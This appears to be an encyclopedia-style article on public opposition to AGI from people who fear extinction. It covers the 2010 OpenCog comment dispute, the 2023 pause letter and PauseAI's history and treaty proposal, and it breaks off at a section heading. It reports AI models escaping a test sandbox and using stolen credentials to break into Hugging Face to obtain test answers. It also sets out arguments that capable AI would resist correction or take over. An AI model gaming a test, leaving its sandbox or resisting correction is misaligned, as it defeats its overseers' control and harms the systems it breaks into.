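# Public opposition to AGI by people who fear for their own and their children's lives

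## What these opponents fear, and who they are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human mental work at least as well as humans do. Several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. Some people think AGI or its successors may kill them and their children, so they want the companies to stop. An early form of this objection appeared in 2010, in comments on a researcher's blog. By 2026, people who shared it had blocked office doors, gone on hunger strike, filed lawsuits and found legislators willing to propose bills.

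Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every mental task. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems designing or training better AI systems, which then do the same. Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. Researchers still argue over the definition of AGI, so *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), defines it loosely as AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks. The exact definition matters little to the opponents, since they object to the overall direction of AI development.

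### The argument that AI could kill everyone

The opponents did not invent the argument they rely on. AI researchers and philosophers worked it out, and in outline it runs like this:

1. AI companies will build systems more capable than humans, perhaps quite suddenly once the systems can improve themselves.
2. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system has the goals its makers intended.
3. A system with different goals, and more ability than the people supervising it, will slip out of their control.
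4. People then die, because the system treats them as an obstacle or uses up what they need to live.

Opponents can cite AI companies' own figures on growing capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, measures the company's models by how long their tasks take a human. Its best model could manage software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. Anthropic added that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) had not arrived and was not inevitable, and that Claude still lagged well behind people at choosing goals. But the company also thought RSI could come sooner than most institutions were ready for, and that it might raise the risk of humans losing control. The worry about speed is that people who design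 and check each new system have some chance of noticing a fault before they build the next one, and RSI would take that chance away.

The difficulty about goals arises because engineers do not write a goal into a modern AI model line by line. They train the model by reinforcing behaviour they like, then look at how it behaves to judge what it has learned. Researchers use the term misalignment for a gap between what the developers intended and what the system pursues. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that this gap may not show until the system has more freedom or ability. In a profile of the San Francisco protesters, Morgan (2026) retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration, in which an AGI told to make as many paperclips as possible gets rid of humanity along the way. The AGI has no malice towards people,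 but its instruction did not include keeping them alive.

The argument for loss of control is that nearly any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has money, computers and influence, so a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction. This was mostly theory until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. According to Nolan, the models found an unknown software flaw, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

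The incident fits the middle of the argument fairly well. The engineers wanted to measure skill, but the models optimized for the score and got out of the closed environment. It is much weaker evidence for the end of the argument, because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself and nobody was hurt. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Even that forecast was about hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to follow if AI grew more powerful without safeguards, and going from there to everybody's death is still an extrapolation.

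One can also find every step plausible and still think the outcome unlikely, because all the steps have to hold. If each had a 60% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of the whole would be about 13%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on preventing misalignment) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade in a similar range, above 10% (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His figure is one man's estimate, and no experiment produces such a number. Protesters have often been less cautious. One banner of Stop AI, a San Francisco group, read "AI Will Kill Us All".

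Other experts reject the argument at a much earlier step. Fisher and Severini describe sceptics who doubt that AI can or will transform society at all. Fisher and Severini think this disagreement depends less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history, such as whether a trend in technology will continue and whether intelligence needs a biological body. Since they wrote in January 2025, progress has gone against the sceptics who expected the trend to flatten. They also argue that knowing today's systems in detail tells an engineer only so much about a hypothetical future one, and this point has held up better. It weakens the authority of both the people who warn and the people who reassure, and Fisher and Severini conclude that the debate needs a wider idea of who counts as an expert.

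### Why lay people think they have grounds

Most people cannot check an argument like this themselves, but they can listen to the people building the systems. Several of those people have said publicly that the systems might kill everyone.

At an investors' event in San Francisco on 12 January 2023, an audience member asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, for his best and worst cases for AI. He said the best case was so good that it was hard to imagine, and the worst was "lights out for all of us". *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023) gives the date. Opponents quote the remark accurately, but in a transcript, *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023), Altman immediately adds that in the short term he worried more about somebody accidentally misusing a very powerful system. He made light of the idea that an AI "wakes up and decides to be evil", but said it was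 impossible to overstate the importance of safety work. So he granted that everyone might die without endorsing the route that opponents fear. Shin (2023) records an earlier and more flippant remark, at least half a joke, that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

On 30 May 2023, two months after an open letter calling for a pause, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories, who include Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. No leader of Meta signed. The organisers kept the statement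 short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the warning when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini object that he treated it as the settled view of experts who were in fact deeply divided.

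The sentence gives no probability, doesn't describe how people would die and doesn't call for a stop, so three chief executives were able to sign it and go back to work on their next models. The opponents find this scandalous because they believe the signatories about the danger and cannot see how the work can go on.

By 2026 the warnings from inside the AI companies had become more specific. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies called on the US government in a signed statement, "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman agreed. President Trump disagreed, saying that "very negative forces"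 were bringing up things that "won't happen", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026).

A more cynical reading is that talk of doom suits the companies. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that chief executives who warn about AI stand to profit from rules that would shut out new competitors. Berkowitz reports that another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, said much the same of Amodei's essay. The suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive still has a product to sell, but it does not fit Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak about the danger, or Coxon, who left the industry altogether. Their departures are good evidence that they meant what they said, though not that they were right, and Hinton has attributed his concern partly to being "mildly depressed".

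### Other reasons for opposing AI

Many people oppose AI for reasons other than a fear that it will kill them. Workers fear for their jobs, writers and artists object to companies using their work without payment, and neighbours of data centres complain about the use of power and water. Others worry about surveillance or autonomous weapons. These objections differ from the fear of extinction in what would settle them. Someone who fears extinction would be just as worried if a company paid every author, moved every data centre and compensated every worker it displaced. A halt at today's level of capability might satisfy that person completely but do nothing for someone whose employer already uses AI to watch them.

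These motives mix, often in the same person. Wynd Kaufmyn, an organiser with Stop AI, told Morgan that for her the cause was about being "anti-establishment" and "anti-fascist", and that the trouble came from corporations running the world. Her group had begun discussing weapons, surveillance, resource use and lost jobs alongside extinction, partly because its new leader thought people who get too scared shut down.

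Crowds at marches are also mixed, so their size is a poor measure of how many people fear for their lives. Before a march in San Francisco in July 2026, its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, expected about 200 people from 13 groups. He passed on the blogger Scott Alexander's description of the participants as about half from the circle worried about AI risk and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups".

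### Who the opponents are

"Ordinary people" is a fair description of these opponents in the sense that they speak as possible victims, but some of them know a lot about AI. Kaufmyn is a retired teacher in her sixties. The founder of PauseAI, one of the main protest groups, is a software entrepreneur. Trazzi is a filmmaker who used to be an AI researcher. The speakers at an earlier march of his included David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, and Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley.

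Several were activists before they turned to AI. Guido Reichstadter, a father of two in his forties, had gone on hunger strike over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's ruling on abortion. He told Morgan that the danger of very powerful AI first occurred to him in college and became concrete with the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. He thought AI systems could become powerful enough to control the world "even without consciousness". Others fear for one particular person. Friends of Sam Kirchner, who founded Stop AI with Reichstadter, said the thought of AI harming his sister was consuming him.

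These opponents usually also object that companies are building AGI without the public's consent. Kaufmyn objects to companies building things that could destroy people's lives "when we are telling them not to". Coxon, from inside the industry, argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has accused governments of letting companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth". People can hold this view without thinking death is likely, as long as they think the risk is real and that nobody asked the public.

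### Pause, conditional pause and ban

The opponents do not all want the same thing, and their demands fall to different people to meet.

The more than 300 people who marched through London on 28 February 2026 wanted the chief executives of the AI companies to publicly support a pause, a temporary halt to training more capable AI models. PauseAI (2026), one of the organisers, described this as a first step towards binding international regulation. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that protesters across the United States asked for a "freeze" and for action by Congress in October. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted only the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

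A conditional pause is a promise by one company to halt if its competitors halt too. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a march in San Francisco because the marchers demanded this, and wrote that he would have stayed away from a general protest against AI. He was impressed that the companies could conceivably agree to such a pause. Trazzi's version of the demand for the July march named China as well as the other major companies.

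A conditional promise to stop answers the companies' main excuse for carrying on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that excuse using the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. A company gains by pressing ahead if its rivals stop, and if they don't, it would lose its position by stopping and the danger would remain. Each company therefore carries on, although all of them might prefer everyone to slow down. A conditional promise removes the risk of stopping alone, since it binds nobody until the others have joined. The prisoner's dilemma may also be too pessimistic, because a chief executive who expected the race to end in everyone's death would gain nothing by winning it and would only need to be sure that the others had stopped. The hard part is verifying that a rival's computers are not training a new model, which is why, according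 to Nolan, the companies want a neutral check with government backing.

A ban is a legal prohibition on building AGI or superintelligence, either permanent or until stated conditions are met. Stop AI wants a permanent, binding international ban on both. An October 2025 petition asked for a prohibition on superintelligence alone, to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. A chief executive can announce a pause, but a ban needs legislators in more than one country because the work could move abroad.

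## OpenCog in 2010: readers who hoped an AGI project would fail

In 2010, people who objected to AGI did so on the comments page of Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who was looking for money to build one. There was no company for them to picket or bill for them to support.

The public had heard warnings before. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves beyond human control, and he urged researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains, forecast in his 2005 book *The Artilect War* that a war over whether to build machines of godlike intelligence would kill billions of people later this century. Joy and de Garis wrote about how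 whole fields might develop over many decades, whereas Goertzel's readers told him directly that they objected to his project.

### A toddler for $25 million

The post that provoked them, on 10 October 2010, was about funding. In *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?*, Goertzel (2010) announced that he had finished a 900-page book on how to build a human-level AGI. He had been refining his design, CogPrime, since about 1996, and he and his colleagues were implementing it in the open-source software OpenCog, but he lacked money.

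OpenCog combined several techniques, including logical inference, language processing and programs that learn from examples. The first goal was an "AGI toddler", a system that would control a robot or a simulated body and respond sensibly to a request such as "Build me something surprising out of blocks." Goertzel wanted about $25 million to fund 33 people for five years, though he thought $10 million might be enough outside the United States. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he had given a talk in 2006 titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and told a later conference audience that he had seven years left, adding that the ten years had assumed people really tried.

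The people who were afraid of OpenCog were afraid of what the design might become, since the existing software was modest. Goertzel estimated that about 40% of the design had been built, and he admitted that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of a brain's abilities. OpenCog could steer a virtual dog that learned by imitation, and it could help a small humanoid robot find its way indoors and answer simple questions. One former contributor complained in the comments that it did nothing.

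### What the readers wrote

The first objector, who was anonymous, was "actually quite glad" that Goertzel was short of money. The objector argued that nobody had solved the problem of "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals reliably include human welfare, and that a system capable of improving itself would only bring the end of the world closer. Another anonymous commenter, perhaps the same person, warned that developers had to get AGI exactly right the first time or lose the future. This commenter saw some value in building parts of such a system, so long as nobody ran it before the theory of Friendly AI was complete. After a long exchange, the commenter hoped that Goertzel would change his mind or else fail, and apologised for wishing failure on his life's work, "but humanity's existence just appears a bit more important". Goertzel later summarised such comments as "I hope you fail", though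 none on the page was that blunt.

The Holocaust comparison came from a commenter with the username nick012000. The commenter argued that even if Goertzel was 99.9% sure his AGI would be safe, the remaining 0.1% chance of killing 6 billion people amounted to 6 million expected deaths, which made going ahead morally equivalent to the Holocaust. Joel Pitt, an OpenCog developer, replied that about 50 million people died every year anyway and that AI might save many of them. In a second comment, nick012000 left out the arithmetic and wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel objected that this turned a small probability into a certainty. He was right about the second comment. The first did include the probability, but nick012000 had chosen the 0.1% figure for the sake of argument, and had equated a small risk to everyone with deliberately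 murdering six million people.

Goertzel said that comments like these had swamped his page and that others had sent him similar private messages, which only he saw. In public, just a handful of people argued this, and many of the others wanted to discuss hardware, fund-raising or the quality of the code. Two readers wrote that the exchange had turned them away from the objectors' side.

The objectors got their ideas from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit, and especially from its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set out his views in a long series of blog posts. The institute had itself helped to start OpenCog. In 2008 it provided the first funding together with Goertzel's company, Novamente. The institute's share paid a couple of programmers to turn part of Novamente's private code into the first version of OpenCog. Goertzel took the title of Director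 of Research at the institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The institute stopped funding the project after a change of leadership, and he stayed on as an adviser. He thought the person who made the Holocaust remark probably had no direct connection with the institute.

None of the objectors on Goertzel's page mentioned their own death or their own children. They wrote about "us all", about humanity and about six billion people. Somebody who expects everyone to die presumably expects to die too, but these readers didn't argue from that. A few weeks later, on LessWrong, the discussion site that had grown up around Yudkowsky's posts, one participant compared making an AGI to having a child, and said he could accept the worst case, which was dying in childbirth. Another answered that this worst case would also kill the whole human race, and speculated that some of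 the people who feared AGI might be parents who did not want to see their kids die.

Outside that circle, Hibbard (2010) warned in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* that machines much more intelligent than humans would probably exist "during the lives of children already born". He mentioned the children to show how near the danger was. At a Harvard conference the same year, Goertzel described AI far beyond human intelligence as scary but not bad. According to The New Atlantis (2010), an audience member interrupted him, shouting that it might decide to wipe people out "like parasites".

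### The "Scary Idea"

People kept asking Goertzel for a proper answer, and on 29 October he posted one. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He had not found a clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together from what people around the institute had told him. It had four premises:

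1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift into something with little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself so fast that humans have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from an AGI without provable safety will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

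Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises and that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but he disputed how likely that was. LessWrong readers discussed his essay in a thread of the same title, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), and by no means all of them were against him.

He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, but he had already told his commenters that it was beside the point because people weren't going to pick a mind at random. They would design AGI deliberately, as an outgrowth of human intelligence, intending to do good. He also wondered whether great intelligence might bring a feeling of connection with other beings, though he was no more certain of this than of the opposite.

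Readers in the LessWrong thread mainly criticized the remark about connection. Some answered that intelligence and empathy can occur in any combination, and pointed to human psychopaths. One defended Goertzel, saying that an AGI would gain more from endless cooperation with humans than from destroying them. This resembles the economic argument from comparative advantage, that someone can benefit from trading even with a partner who is worse at everything. But that argument applies only if the partner cannot be turned into something more useful. If an AGI could make better machinery from human bodies, it would gain more by doing that than by trading. One reader found it humbling that his wholehearted support would be worth less to such a system than his spleen.

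None of this answers Goertzel's better point, that the designers would be trying to make the AGI benevolent. Whether trying is enough depends on how hard it is to give a machine human values. Goertzel doubted that these values were fragile, because they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. He thought that if part of the system disappeared, the rest would develop something related to replace it. A reader on LessWrong answered that drift was a lesser worry than getting roughly human values into a machine in the first place. The reader thought this was harder than most AGI programmers realised, so they would settle for something crude. Goertzel called human values "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", which the reader took as a reason for more care.

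Later AI systems have reduced part of this difficulty, because models learn a great deal about human values from human text, so nobody had to write those values out in code. But a model that has learned what people want can still pursue something else, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of their test environment.

Goertzel was more confident about hard takeoff. He thought it was possible, though he could not estimate the odds, but very unlikely before a system had plainly shown the intelligence of a very clever human. He expected progress up to that level to be somewhat gradual, which would give researchers time to study AGI toddlers. Progress since then has supported this expectation. AI models have passed through many levels at which people could examine them, even though the pace has become very fast. We don't yet know what will happen once AI systems do most of the work of improving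 themselves, and Goertzel's argument was not meant to rule out a hard takeoff at that stage.

### Proof or experiment

Goertzel admitted that he had no strong sense of how a hard takeoff would turn out for humans. It would depend on features of the AGI that researchers had yet to discover by experimenting. The institute's supporters wanted a proof beforehand, and he gave several reasons for thinking that they would never get one:

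- A mathematical proof applies to an ideal computer. Real computers obey the laws of physics, and physicists revise those from time to time.
- No proof can exclude everything outside the model. Goertzel's deliberately silly example was a race of aliens waiting to eat humanity as soon as it reaches an IQ of 333.
- To prove that a system will always pursue a goal, one first has to state the goal precisely, and nobody can do that for "safety" or "friendliness".
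- An intelligent system with limited computing power will probably have to be somewhat unpredictable. Goertzel had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might allow a proof, but it needed far too much computation to build.

His plan differed from theirs on more than the question of proof. He proposed that researchers build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their behaviour and ethics, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. He therefore allowed for a pause, but only after people had built the systems his critics feared.

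Several people in the LessWrong thread agreed that a complete proof was out of reach. One pointed out that nobody had managed a formal proof for anything nearly so complex, and that the proof would be as likely to contain mistakes as the program. The same person still wanted researchers to move in that direction, because they were publishing everything and taking no precautions. A sterner reply was that having no plan known to be good does not justify following one whose safety is unknown. This is a fair criticism of Goertzel, who could at most show that the institute's remedy would not work. A critic could accept every item on his list and still conclude that nobody should build AGI, a conclusion many protesters later reached.

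The thread's sharpest disagreement was about testing. Programmers normally find bugs by running a program, and untested software nearly always has some. One reader expected an untested self-improving AGI to have bugs in the "not killing us all" parts. But if running the program could set off a hard takeoff, the test itself would be dangerous. Others thought this absurd and said that anyone able to build an intelligent machine could also build an enclosure to test it in. A third group worried that if careful researchers waited for a proof before building anything, somebody less careful would finish first. They suggested it might be safer to build the AI and prevent it from modifying itself until the proof was ready.

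### From possible to likely

Goertzel's most lasting objection was that showing something frightening to be possible is "a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely". He had asked Yudkowsky and two others at the institute for such an argument and said none had ever given him one. His commenters sent him to a post by Yudkowsky on the fragility of human values, where he read that the full defence was too long to summarise.

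LessWrong readers did no better at first, offering a list of links and a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky. One complained that a newcomer would need a single well-organised statement. A follow-up post, *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), asked the institute to state its probabilities and explain how it had reached them. In the earlier thread, a reader with similar doubts had written that the evidence did not justify giving people nightmares or leaving Holocaust comparisons on researchers' blogs. Goertzel had listed Nick Bostrom among the thinkers who rejected the Scary Idea, but in 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for taking the danger seriously.

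Goertzel noticed that when he pressed people for the argument, they tended to retreat from saying AGI would almost certainly kill everyone to saying he could not be sure it wouldn't. The second claim is much easier to defend, but it applies to many technologies. One LessWrong reader compared it with the economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate change. Weitzman had shown that when even the probabilities are uncertain, the expected loss from a catastrophe can become infinite, which seems to justify spending almost anything to prevent it. The reader objected that one could say the same of murderous aliens or killer vacuum cleaners.

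The objection is sound against anyone who treats a bare possibility as a forecast. But to justify building AGI, Goertzel had to think the danger was small enough to accept, and he said he did not know the answer to the crucial question of what a hard takeoff would do to humans. That uncertainty is a poor basis for predicting doom, and not a much better one for a five-year plan to build AGI. His plan was defensible in 2010 because the actual software, a virtual dog, was too weak to take over the world.

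He ended with an accusation of his own, that if people avoided creating beneficial AGI because of speculative worries, "then you're killing my grandma", since AGI would be able to cure diseases and lengthen life. This was partly a joke, made to match the Holocaust remark, and it was the first mention of anyone's family in the dispute. He also thought the whole question academic, because humanity would not voluntarily stop technological progress, whatever Bill Joy and others wrote.

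### What became of OpenCog

The quarrel grew more polite. In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, held a long written debate with Goertzel, published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). In it, Goertzel accepted that an uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence could destroy everything people value. A month later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote that no method was likely to guarantee a friendly AGI, but that developers had choices other than holding AGI back or "plunging recklessly into the complete unknown".

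OpenCog continued without the $25 million and did not produce an AGI toddler within the five years. Ten years after the quarrel, Goertzel was still OpenCog's designer, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020). He had also founded SingularityNET, an AI network, and was chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which made the humanoid robot Sophia. His group later began rebuilding the software under the name OpenCog Hyperon. By then other organisations had overtaken it by a different method, training very large neural networks on huge amounts of text, and the protesters of the 2020s targeted those organisations instead.

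## The first street protests: PauseAI from 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable AI model open to the public. Later that month, an open letter and a magazine essay spread the fear of AGI to a far larger audience than LessWrong had ever reached. By the end of May, a few people had protested outside an office in Brussels, repeating a demand from the letter.

### The letter and the lost tooth

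The letter was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It is dated 22 March, but newspapers did not pick it up until a week later. The signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies would not. During the pause, the companies and outside experts were to write shared safety rules that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not explain what should happen if this took longer than six months.

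The letter was signed by 31,810 people, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Their worries included propaganda, job losses and "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people. They also objected to "unelected tech leaders" making decisions about these risks. The letter does not use the word "extinction" or mention anyone's family.

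No company paused. Altman complained that the signatories had left out "most technical nuance" about where to pause, and added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and others objected that the signatories were promoting a science-fiction scenario and neglecting the harm AI was already doing.

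Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose posts had inspired Goertzel's critics in 2010, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March, he granted that a six-month pause was better than nothing. But he argued that the danger would come once AI was smarter than humans, and that nobody could calculate beforehand where the critical thresholds lay.

Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* described the grief of seeing a daughter, Nina, lose her first tooth and thinking that she would not get a chance to grow up. If insiders were talking about that, he wrote, it was too late for political manoeuvres over a six-month pause. He demanded "Shut it all down", and wanted countries to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. If they ever agreed to this, he and his partner would hold each other and say that "maybe Nina will live". He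 thought such a drastic policy could pass only if politicians realised that "their own kids are going to die too".

Goertzel's critics had not argued like this. The appeal is easy to grasp, because a parent needs no theory about the value of humanity to want a daughter to grow up. But it doesn't make the danger more likely. One reader objected that no existing argument was rigorous enough to justify saying flatly that everyone will die. The reader also said that Yudkowsky had passed off his own household's feelings, which were at the extreme end of expert opinion, as "the insider conversation". That seems fair for 2023. Many insiders signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction two months later, but they could do so without expecting a child to die.

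### A handful of people in Brussels

Joep Meindertsma ran a software firm in the Netherlands and had worried about AI since reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By the spring of 2023 he had concluded that work on making AI safe was falling behind work on making it capable, and that humanity might be "facing extinction in a short frame of time". He felt he had to get other people to act, so he put his job on hold and in May founded PauseAI in Utrecht, beginning with a Discord server. According to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, the open letter inspired the name.

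The first protest took place that same month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, during an event on AI. Only a handful of people took part, as Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI recall in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026). In November members protested outside Bletchley Park in England, where governments were holding the first AI Safety Summit and signed a declaration that AI might cause catastrophic harm. Meindertsma considered this a small first step and wanted binding treaties, like the one that protects the ozone layer. On 13 May 2024, before the next summit in Seoul, people protested in 13 countries. In San Francisco some held signs for OpenAI's staff, such as "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience".

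By June 2026 PauseAI had more than 15 national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Da Rui and Fournes, now its chief executive, put the number of supporters and volunteers in the thousands. Committed membership is much smaller, and the French chapter, which they present as the model, had just over a hundred paying members. PauseAI's biggest demonstration was the London march of February 2026.

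### The proposal

PauseAI wants a good deal more than six months. PauseAI (2024) set out its plan in a proposal dated 9 October of that year. Individual countries could start at once, above all the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are. But no country or company will give up its lead for long while others carry on, so the main aim is a treaty between all members of the United Nations. It would work as follows:

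- An international agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have to approve large training runs and the release of new models.
- Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it has over 10^12 parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), if training it takes over 10^25 arithmetical operations, or if its developers expect it to outperform GPT-4.
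- Inspectors would look for forbidden training runs by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, visiting data centres and chip factories, and encouraging whistleblowers.
- Companies could release a model only after independent testers had found no dangerous capabilities in it.
- Even a controllable superintelligence would need strong democratic control, because PauseAI thinks it too powerful for any one company or country.

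Narrow systems, such as software that spots cancer in images, would be exempt. The proposal would also slow the companies indirectly by banning training on copyrighted material and making companies liable for crimes that people commit with their models. In the long run, PauseAI also wants to restrict the publication of more efficient training methods and the development of faster chips, because it expects that training a superintelligence could one day cost a few thousand dollars. A later version (PauseAI, 2026) included a veto that would let a large enough coalition of countries block the release of a superhuman system even if it was safe, or object to the values its makers had given it.

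PauseAI's proposed pause has no end date and is in substance a ban until stated conditions are met. The group accepts that researchers may never find a way to align such systems, and that in that case nobody should ever train them.

The threshold is also out of date. Many models now in everyday use are well beyond GPT-4, so the second clause would stop companies from training successors to products that people already rely on. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which a limit on training would not prevent. One sympathetic critic was less afraid of large companies than of hobbyists and independent researchers, who might discover far more efficient methods on ordinary computers. The clauses on publication and chips address this danger, but they are the most intrusive part of the plan. PauseAI compares the ban on publishing algorithms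 to existing bans on illegal pornography.

### Rules and money

PauseAI keeps its protests within the law. Two early members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman, "I kicked them out," and the two men founded Stop AI. PauseAI US is legally separate from PauseAI and had three employees in 2026. Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild animal welfare.

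Every member of the international group signs a code of conduct, and the central office can take the PauseAI name away from a chapter that breaks the rules. The group strictly forbids violence. Police arrested a man for an attack on Altman's home who had posted on PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI responded by condemning "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", as quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

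The international group spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, which spent $17 million in 2024. In June 2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that their money would run out in October. They needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. The $600,000 was spread across 15 countries and volunteers did most of the work, so it is unlikely that rich donors manufactured the protests, as opponents of AI regulation sometimes suspect.

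### Meta and the release of model weights, 2023

On 29 September 2023, Elmore led a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco. It was about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. OpenAI and Google kept their weights private and let customers use the models only through an interface. Meta had given researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models that February. Someone leaked them on the message board 4chan, and Meta later released a successor, Llama 2.

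In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) argued that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety measures. She called Meta's releases of weights irreversible because a company cannot recall a file that people have already copied, and DailyAI reported that she stressed this loss of control. She wanted Meta to stop publishing weights before it had more dangerous models to publish, take the risks of AI seriously and accept responsibility for the harm its models caused. The press notice in insideHPC, *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), summed up these demands as a call for "responsible release".

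One commenter on her side, in the discussion of *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, objected to her statement that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe". The commenter said that the models of 2023 were much less dangerous than the ones most AI safety people were worried about, and feared that the public would take the protest for a complaint about chatbots saying bad things. The commenter suggested attacking Meta's policy for what future models might do. This was good advice, because a reader who tried Llama 2 and found it harmless would have had reason to distrust the protesters about everything else.

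Supporters of open release had a more basic disagreement. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* mentions their view that openness is the only way to make AI trustworthy, since outsiders can then examine the models. They also thought openness spread power more widely. This is awkward for a group that wants democratic control of AI, because the public depends on a few companies if only those companies hold the weights. Elmore's demand therefore makes most sense as part of PauseAI's larger plan, in which the companies would have to stop as well.

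Meta did not give way, and was still releasing Llama models in 2025. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the safety documentation for Llama 4 was about as thin as the Google report that PauseAI protested against that summer.

### Google DeepMind and the missing safety report, 2025

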